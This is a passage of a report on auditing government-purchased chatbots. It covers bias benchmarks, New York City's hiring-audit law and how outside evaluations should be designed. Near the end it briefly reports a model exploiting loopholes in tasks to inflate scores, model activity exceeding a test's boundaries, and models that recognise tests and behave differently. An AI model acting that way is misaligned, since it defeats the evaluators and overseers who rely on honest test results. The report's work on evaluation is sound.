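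Developers often rely on existing benchmarks instead. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text says who it was. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered all the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those where the text supplied the answer. Its bias score on the latter was −0.91%, where zero means that its errors leaned neither towards stereotypes nor away from them.

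A model can get a good bias score on BBQ and still give wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored close to zero, at 1.77%, but got more than a quarter of the clear questions wrong. Because BBQ covers stereotypes rather than benefit rules, it also can't show whether a Spanish speaker gets the right income limit.

### Paired prompts

Political bias needs a different kind of test, because there is often no correct answer to compare with. In *paired-prompt* testing, the tester asks a model to give two opposing sides the same kind of help, then compares the answers. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws, and the other for one against them. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated the sides differently, even if every sentence is true.

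Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine types of task, from essays to jokes. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model graded each pair for even-handedness and recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view and how often the tested model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
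| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins, and Claude's include an instruction to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts, which may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, although Gemini still scored highest. Anthropic later corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

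By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the gain came from treating the two sides more equally in humorous stories and in attempts to persuade the user. These are real improvements on this test, but Anthropic had published the questions the year before, so an auditor would want to ask whether the training data included any of them or very similar ones.

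### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. It describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 looked for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
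- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored worst at 0.138, followed by GPT-4o at 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on calmly worded questions. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in a hundred was biased. A buyer would need the rate among political responses, which OpenAI did not give.

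The test used American English and left out answers that involved a web search. OpenAI said early results elsewhere were similar but did not report them in detail.

### What outsiders found

Outside researchers have generally found more slant. In the largest survey, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw.

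Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers judged nearly all the models to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. According to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning model when the researchers repeated the survey in late summer 2025. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has promoted it as an antidote to "woke" AI.

Schaul (2026) put the researchers' questions to newer models for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limiting answers to 30 words and sorting them by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 43% and Grok 4.3 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

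Anthropic objected that Schaul's set-up did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. But Schaul had asked every question five times and found the results fairly stable. The word limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers either, since Gemini fit both sides into 30 words. Schaul disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose model performed worst.

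### Why the results differ

Grok scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, and American readers judged it the most left-leaning model of all. Both results can be right, because the tests asked the models to do different things:

| Test | What the model had to do | Who judged | What counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer questions written from five political angles | GPT-5 | Few signs of the five faults |
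| Anthropic | Help each of two opposing sides | Claude | Equally good help for both |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Answer a policy question | Members of the public | Readers saw no partisan slant |
| Schaul | Answer a policy question in 30 words | A reporter | Arguments from both sides |

A model could say yes when asked whether to abolish the death penalty, yet write equally good essays for and against abolition. It would do well on paired prompts and badly in Schaul's audit. So if a developer reports 95% on paired prompts and an external audit finds one-sided answers 43% of the time, neither result shows that the other is wrong. The two evaluations also tested different versions of Claude, months apart.

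Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a political quiz that asks how far the respondent agrees with a series of statements. The study used 300 set-ups that varied in, for example, the language and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. The same quiz features in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. OpenAI objects that tests of this kind cover only a small part of everyday use. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules to other languages and finds that a model's neutrality varies with the language of the prompt. A chatbot's good score in English is therefore weak evidence that it is neutral in Spanish.

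Hall thinks developers should not grade themselves. In *AI's Political Architecture*, he argues that a model with a slant may not recognise it, and reports that models' ratings of bias often differ from the public's. He discloses paid work on unrelated matters for Meta, which also makes models. Anthropic partly addressed this concern by having GPT-5 regrade some of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

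That shows the grading was consistent, but two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models asked to classify news often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19% of far-left content and only 2% of far-right content. Comparing the quality of two essays differs from placing an article on a political scale, so this finding is a reason to check Claude's grading but does not prove it wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 also sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4.

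Evaluators can count a model's refusal to help one side as bias or treat it as missing data. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat different countries in international conflicts. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise of a question for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of pairs. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made both models look much less biased. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores tone separately from how much practical help each side gets, which seems wiser than blending the two. In contrast, the company Forum AI reported that chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a figure that doesn't show how much of the problem was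 bias.

Presenting both sides of every question is itself a choice. Gemini was the only model in Schaul's test to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory for its resources. Some readers will call that admirably balanced, and others will think a good model should have declined to make the argument. Federal buyers face the same problem, because the two Unbiased AI Principles call for truth as well as neutrality. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the survey researchers said they were measuring what users perceive, not what companies intend, so their results can't establish that a developer deliberately built in a slant.

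Gemini came out as the most balanced model in Anthropic's test, in the 2025 survey and in Schaul's, even though they used different questions, judges and model versions. That agreement is more credible than any single percentage.

To show that a developer's figure is wrong, an outsider has to repeat the developer's test on the same model version with the same settings and get a different result. Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so anyone can try. OpenAI's account gives sample questions and a shortened version of the instructions, so outsiders can imitate the test but not repeat it exactly.

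### Using the reseller's report in the audit

Auditors of company accounts face a similar decision when a client has internal auditors. They may use that work if the people who did it were competent and reasonably objective, and they repeat some of it themselves. The laboratory can treat a developer's bias analysis the same way, provided that:

1. The analysis measures something the agency's criteria mention.
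2. The developer names the version and settings, and the chatbot still uses them.
3. The developer chose the metric, groups and pass mark before seeing the results, or discloses the alternatives it tried.
4. The laboratory can read the questions, the raw answers and the grading instructions, including those from runs that the developer discarded.
5. The analysts did not report to the people selling the model.
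6. When the laboratory reruns a sample, it gets much the same results.

If the developer won't supply the fourth item, the laboratory can still mention the analysis but should not rest a conclusion on it.

Suppose the reseller's report makes four claims, all about the developer's model:

| Claim | What the laboratory does with it |
|---|---|
| The model was even-handed on 97% of paired political prompts | Reruns a sample, then puts some pairs to the chatbot with the reseller's instructions loaded |
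| Its score on BBQ was close to zero | Records it as background |
| It answered 98% of English questions correctly and 94% of Spanish ones, a ratio of 0.96 | Recalculates the figures and runs its own test |
| The developer filtered biased material out of the training data | Attributes the claim to the developer, unless it can inspect the data or the filter |

The political claim is the easiest to handle, because a short rerun is enough to check that the reseller's instructions haven't made the model less even-handed. They might have, since Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change a model's even-handedness.

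The third claim needs the most work. Spanish speakers were three times as likely as English speakers to get a wrong answer (6% compared with 2%). The ratio of 0.96 is far above four-fifths because it compares the rates of correct answers, 94% and 98%. The agency should judge this claim by the rate of wrong answers instead.

The laboratory must ask the finished chatbot matched questions in both languages, and the specialists who grade the answers should not know the developer's results. If the laboratory finds errors in 10% of the Spanish answers, the developer's 6% may still be correct for the model alone. The reseller's instructions or a badly translated rule could explain the difference. The agency should base its decision on the 10% error rate, since that was measured on the finished chatbot.

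## What New York City's bias audit law produced

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. No other government had required bias audits of commercial software before, so the city's experience is the best field evidence on how such a rule works.

### Which tools the law covers

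New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

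Coverage therefore depends partly on how the employer uses the tool. Suppose two banks buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and two other factors 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't need one.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men, an impact ratio of 0.806.

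For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. This comparison can miss large differences among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if men have all of the top 20 scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

Auditors may do more than this minimum, but the law does not require them to test for bias by age or disability, or to check whether high scorers do the job well. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved software that rejected older applicants. The law's required calculations would not have detected this.

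Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's size and selection rate. In the city's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, and an auditor could leave it out because they fall under the 2% threshold. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The exemption therefore has a sound statistical reason, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection.

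The audit must use records from real hiring if there are enough of them, and several employers may pool theirs. They need not have been filling the same kind of job, according to the official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Pooling can hide serious problems, as these invented figures show:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
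|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Supermarket | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled audit | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the pooled figure. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

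### What the employer must publish

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the law does not require the employer to provide one.

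The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although the employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The city's rules require an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and disqualify anyone who:

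- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The ban on people who worked on the tool has no time limit, so it is stricter than the European Union's 12-month rule. The other two bans are much looser than GAO's approach, because they do not mention family ties, job negotiations or other services the auditor hopes to sell. The audit fee evidently does not count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. A firm that earned most of its income from auditing one vendor's tools could probably qualify too, unless somebody successfully argued that it was incapable of impartial judgement.

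The city does not approve auditors, so nobody checks them beforehand. A vendor may hire an auditor and offer the result to its customers, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit took place.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested in the autumn of 2023 whether a job seeker could find what employers had to publish. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. They checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, which turned up two more reports.

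| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 380 did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might be looking for an auditor, might have put the report where nobody can find it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. They could count employers that complied but could not calculate a violation rate, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

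Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply. One published an audit report with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. The students never submitted applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emailed to applicants.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below four-fifths (0.8). Reports left out another 20% of ratios, mostly for indigenous people, under the exemption for small groups. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers with bad results were keeping them private. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

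### What auditors said

A companion study, *Auditing Work* by Groves and colleagues (2024), supports that suspicion. They interviewed people in the audit industry, who said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors have an interest in saying that the market is full of problems that need audits, but they gain little from admitting that clients withhold the results.

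Employers have a financial reason not to publish an unfavorable audit result. A year of daily fines comes to at most $547,500, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. A company's lawyers may well advise it to risk the fine instead of publishing.

Getting data was also difficult because most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually see the vendor's training data or how the model works. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the interviews by Groves and colleagues as evidence of another problem, disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

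The auditor's duties are also unclear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, notes that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules and do very different amounts of work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of metrics, the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's weak points. They work for an audit firm that built software to help employers comply.

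### The state audits the city

An audit published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, public posting and the independence of the bias auditors. The department had a workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but used neither in its review.

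The 17 are potential violations, and closer review might show that some are not violations. On the other hand, the comparison covered only companies that had published something, so it leaves out employers that published no audit at all.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When state auditors made test complaints through the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if every call had reached the department, complaints would have uncovered few violations, because applicants who get no notice are unlikely to know that software rejected them.

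Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Either way, the department could have read published reports carefully.

### What the city has changed

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

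Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. WilmerHale defends companies under investigation, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the risk of enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech on the city's AI strategy. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

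More staff could fix the misrouted calls and careless reviews. They would have more trouble with employers who say the law does not apply to them, because the city would have to learn how much weight each employer gives to a score.

### The case for the law

Before the law, a job applicant in New York had almost no way to see an impact ratio for a commercial hiring tool. Within a month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of them from vendors that the law did not require to publish anything. The law also gave audit firms a reason to hire people and develop methods. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The researchers thought the law's best chance of changing the industry was to make employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

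The public record also allowed outside criticism. The department took its 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the state could check the department's work against the same reports. If employers had sent confidential audits to the city, outsiders might never have learned how poor the reviews were.

These are real benefits, but nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Employers that abandon software may go back to more biased human screeners, whose decisions no one has to audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027, but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's efforts to test for bias.

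### Why the results were weak

Letting employers decide whether the law applied to them probably weakened it most, since 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers used that discretion. A federal audit rule would share this weakness if it relied on OMB's definition of high-impact AI, which also depends on how much a decision relies on the output. Agencies have already reclassified systems under that definition. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A federal equivalent might cover any chatbot that answers people's questions about their own eligibility, which would give the head of claimant services much less room to dispute whether the rule applies.

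The criteria are narrow because of how the city drafted the law. The city chose which groups to compare, allowed data from different jobs to be pooled, and set no pass mark. A federal rule could require tests of accuracy as well as impact ratios, and specify what happens when a system fails.

The law's drafting is also partly responsible for the poor data. Employers that don't record applicants' race or sex aren't allowed to have the auditor infer it, so they may have to use pooled records or test data, and the city set no standards for test data. A benefits agency could avoid much of this problem because an auditor can write matched questions for a chatbot without records of past users. The agency would still need the developer's cooperation to see how the model was trained, as New York's employers do.

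The department was mostly responsible for the weak enforcement, although small fines and the lack of a central register of reports made its job harder. Federal agencies could easily be just as lax, since OMB has declined to commit to particular penalties. But unlike the city, an agency buying a chatbot can require the audit in the contract and refuse to pay without it.

The evidence against the auditors themselves is weaker. The employer or vendor usually chooses and pays them, an arrangement that can corrupt results, as pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Some of the 17 potential problems New York State found also concerned independence. But if clients are hiding unfavourable reports, some auditors must be writing them, and stricter independence rules would not have made those clients publish. A federal rule with every safeguard from Gujarat could still produce few reports if agencies could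 decide that it did not apply to them.

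## The access and test design an outside evaluation needs

Even when a laboratory is expert and has no stake in the result, the agency may learn almost nothing from its report about what the chatbot will tell claimants. Suppose the reseller gives the laboratory a demonstration copy that uses last year's benefit rules and has its content filters turned off. The laboratory tests it with 300 questions from a public benchmark that the developer probably used in training, has a model from the same developer grade the answers, and reports no serious errors.

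### What the evaluator can see

The argument over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which pointed out that outside audits of the leading private models had mostly been *black-box*, meaning the auditor enters inputs and reads the outputs. With *white-box* access, an auditor can also study the model's internal workings and train it further. The paper calls access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results *outside-the-box*.

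For a purchased chatbot, it helps to separate four levels:

| What the evaluator gets | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the chatbot answered these questions wrongly, and roughly how often it would get similar ones wrong | Why it made a mistake, or that a fault never occurs |
| Outputs, logs and system prompts | Which version answered, and whether the reseller's instructions or a bad benefit rule caused an error | Whether the developer's model has faults that the instructions happen to hide |
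| Model internals | Whether the model registers something like a claimant's ethnicity, and whether further training brings back behaviour the developer suppressed | Whether the developer chose its data responsibly |
| Training data, documents and staff | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what the developer knew about a fault | How the finished chatbot behaves, unless somebody also tests it |

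Outputs are the most important evidence for the agency, because a wrong income limit harms a claimant whatever caused it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it works on any kind of model while exposing fewer of the developer's secrets.

Black-box testing is limited because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users who mention their politics. If she sees only the outputs, all she can do is collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the internals also lets her check whether a simple classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if the user is liberal or conservative. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, and that result is much stronger evidence than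 a few hundred conversations without pandering. The opposite result would prove little, since a model can represent a user's politics internally and still treat everyone alike. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself is no substitute, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached the answer.

More recent work adds information and time to the list of things an evaluator needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access, from plain queries with minimal information up to full access with comprehensive information. They designed the scheme for testing dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, so much of it is more than a benefits agency needs. But they class the system prompt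 as minimal information, so a reseller has little excuse for withholding it.

Charnock and colleagues also provide evidence on how much time evaluators need. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators got about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed.

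Access has improved somewhat. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that since GPT-5, two outside testing groups, METR and Apollo, have been able to read the company's models' reasoning traces (records of intermediate reasoning). In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft EU rules that would go much further, covering model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

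### What developers object to

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out the model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff time.

The risk is real. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. But those incidents occurred in hacking tests, some of which deliberately use lowered safeguards. Testing a chatbot's answers about survivors' benefits doesn't require lowering its safeguards.

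Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of reply:

- **Supervised remote access.** The developer runs the evaluator's analysis on its own servers, so the weights never leave. The evaluator can first build the analysis on a mock model.
- **Secure facilities.** The evaluator works in a controlled room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, which have rather more to hide.
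- **Confidentiality terms.** Financial auditors see trade secrets all the time, under contracts that punish disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file the evaluator opens.

Auditors add a leak risk on top of the one from a developer's employees, though Casper and colleagues also argue that the employees may be the bigger risk because rivals keep recruiting them. Designing remote access to a model's internals that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

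The agency can avoid most of this dispute, because its laboratory can see the reseller's instructions, the filter settings and the logs under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The agreement should leave the laboratory free to report its findings and to list anything it asked to see but didn't get.

### Before the first question

The laboratory should settle the criteria first. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends that evaluators write down why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before they start. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. For the chatbot, somebody has to decide whether "you may not qualify" counts as an error when the widow does qualify.

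The laboratory should then test the chatbot as claimants will use it. It should record the model's version, its settings and which company's servers run it. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, and that a faulty set-up can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to spot in the average score.

### Choosing the questions

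*Held-out test data* are questions that the developer and the vendor have not seen. If the questions, or close variants, were in the training data, a model may recall the answers without being able to work them out. OMB already tells agencies to withhold their test data from vendors.

NIST has started a programme that offers this kind of test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme runs models on blind data in a sealed-off environment. It began with image analysis, so it won't help the benefits agency yet. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (PYMNTS) reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results.

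Evaluators can also spoil a test by adjusting their prompts or grading rules until the results on the test questions look sensible, because those results no longer show how the chatbot handles new questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests dividing the questions into a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It offers those shares as a rule of thumb for evaluators trying to draw out a model's best performance. A laboratory testing a finished chatbot has only its grading rules to tune, so it could tune them on 50 questions and save the rest for the final score.

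The test questions should resemble the ones claimants ask. A tester might write, "What are the eligibility criteria for survivors' benefits?", while a claimant is more likely to write, "my husband past away in june do i get his check". The laboratory can draw questions at random from telephone transcripts and add extra ones on rare subjects where a mistake does great harm. It should then report those subjects separately, or weight them back to their real share, so that the extra questions don't distort the overall error rate.

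A second specialist should check the answer key too. OpenAI lists incorrect answers and ambiguous questions among the common faults in evaluations, and benefit rules change often enough that last year's correct answer may now be wrong.

### How many questions

Suppose the laboratory asks 300 questions, picked at random from those claimants ask, and no answer wrongly turns away an eligible person. If a share *p* of all answers had this error, the chance of finding none in 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So at 95% confidence, the laboratory can say only that the error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a million answers could still wrongly turn away about 10,000 people.

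A test of 300 answers can easily miss a lower violation rate. If a chatbot's true rate is 0.5%, or 5,000 violations per million answers, the chance of seeing none in the test is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%.

| Questions, all answered without a violation | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Violations in a million answers at that rate | Chance of missing a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
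| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | Almost none |

A quick way to get the second column is to divide three by the number of questions.

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately, and a clean result rules out less when the group has fewer questions. If half of the 300 questions are in Spanish, a clean result rules out only rates above 2% for Spanish speakers. If 20 of them are Spanish questions about survivors' benefits, a clean result is compatible with the chatbot wrongly turning away as many as 14% of the people who ask them. An agency that wants more assurance for that group has to pay for more than 20 such questions.

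### Asking again

The International Network notes that a language model can answer the same question differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how the host's computers group requests.

If the chatbot gets a particular question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Asking five times cuts that to 33%. The laboratory should report the average across attempts, because a claimant usually asks once. Counting a question as correct if the chatbot gets it right at least once in five tries would make the chatbot look far more reliable than it is.

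Asking 300 questions five times gives 1,500 answers, but the laboratory can't use 1,500 in the calculation above, because five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If they always were, the extra 1,200 answers would add no information. The laboratory needs a method that treats repeated answers as a group. NIST published one in 2026 that uses generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), and tried it on the scores of 22 leading language models. In many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

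### Who grades the answers

Grading thousands of answers by hand would take specialists weeks, so the laboratory will probably want a language model to do the first round of grading. It should not use one made by the developer whose model it is testing.

AI models used as judges can favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously. The effect was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the choice of judge could decide which model looked better. Weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and one Llama model scored its own answers too harshly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that grade image descriptions, found some self-preference in every model it covered. It also found that the Chinese Qwen models tended to favour one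 another.

An AI judge may score models from its own family higher because their answers are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that crude comparisons confuse this with bias. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so using a judge from another company reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Using the developer's grader raises concerns besides favouritism. The laboratory sends it every question and answer, so the questions are no longer secret. The developer can also change the grader between tests. Even if the grades are fair, the company under review has supplied part of the judgement, and a reader can't easily tell how much that affected the results.

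Whichever model does the grading, people have to check both the answers it passed and those it failed. Suppose the chatbot gets 30 of 300 Spanish answers wrong and the grader catches 18. The laboratory would report an error rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%. Rereading only the failed answers would not reveal the other 12 mistakes, because they are among the 282 answers the grader passed. A specialist who rereads 100 of those 282 will find about four.

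Checking how a model completed its tasks can greatly change an evaluation's result. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can no longer safely assume that the results of a black-box audit match how a system behaves in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treated this match as guaranteed and counted it as an advantage of black-box audits, which was reasonable in 2024. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

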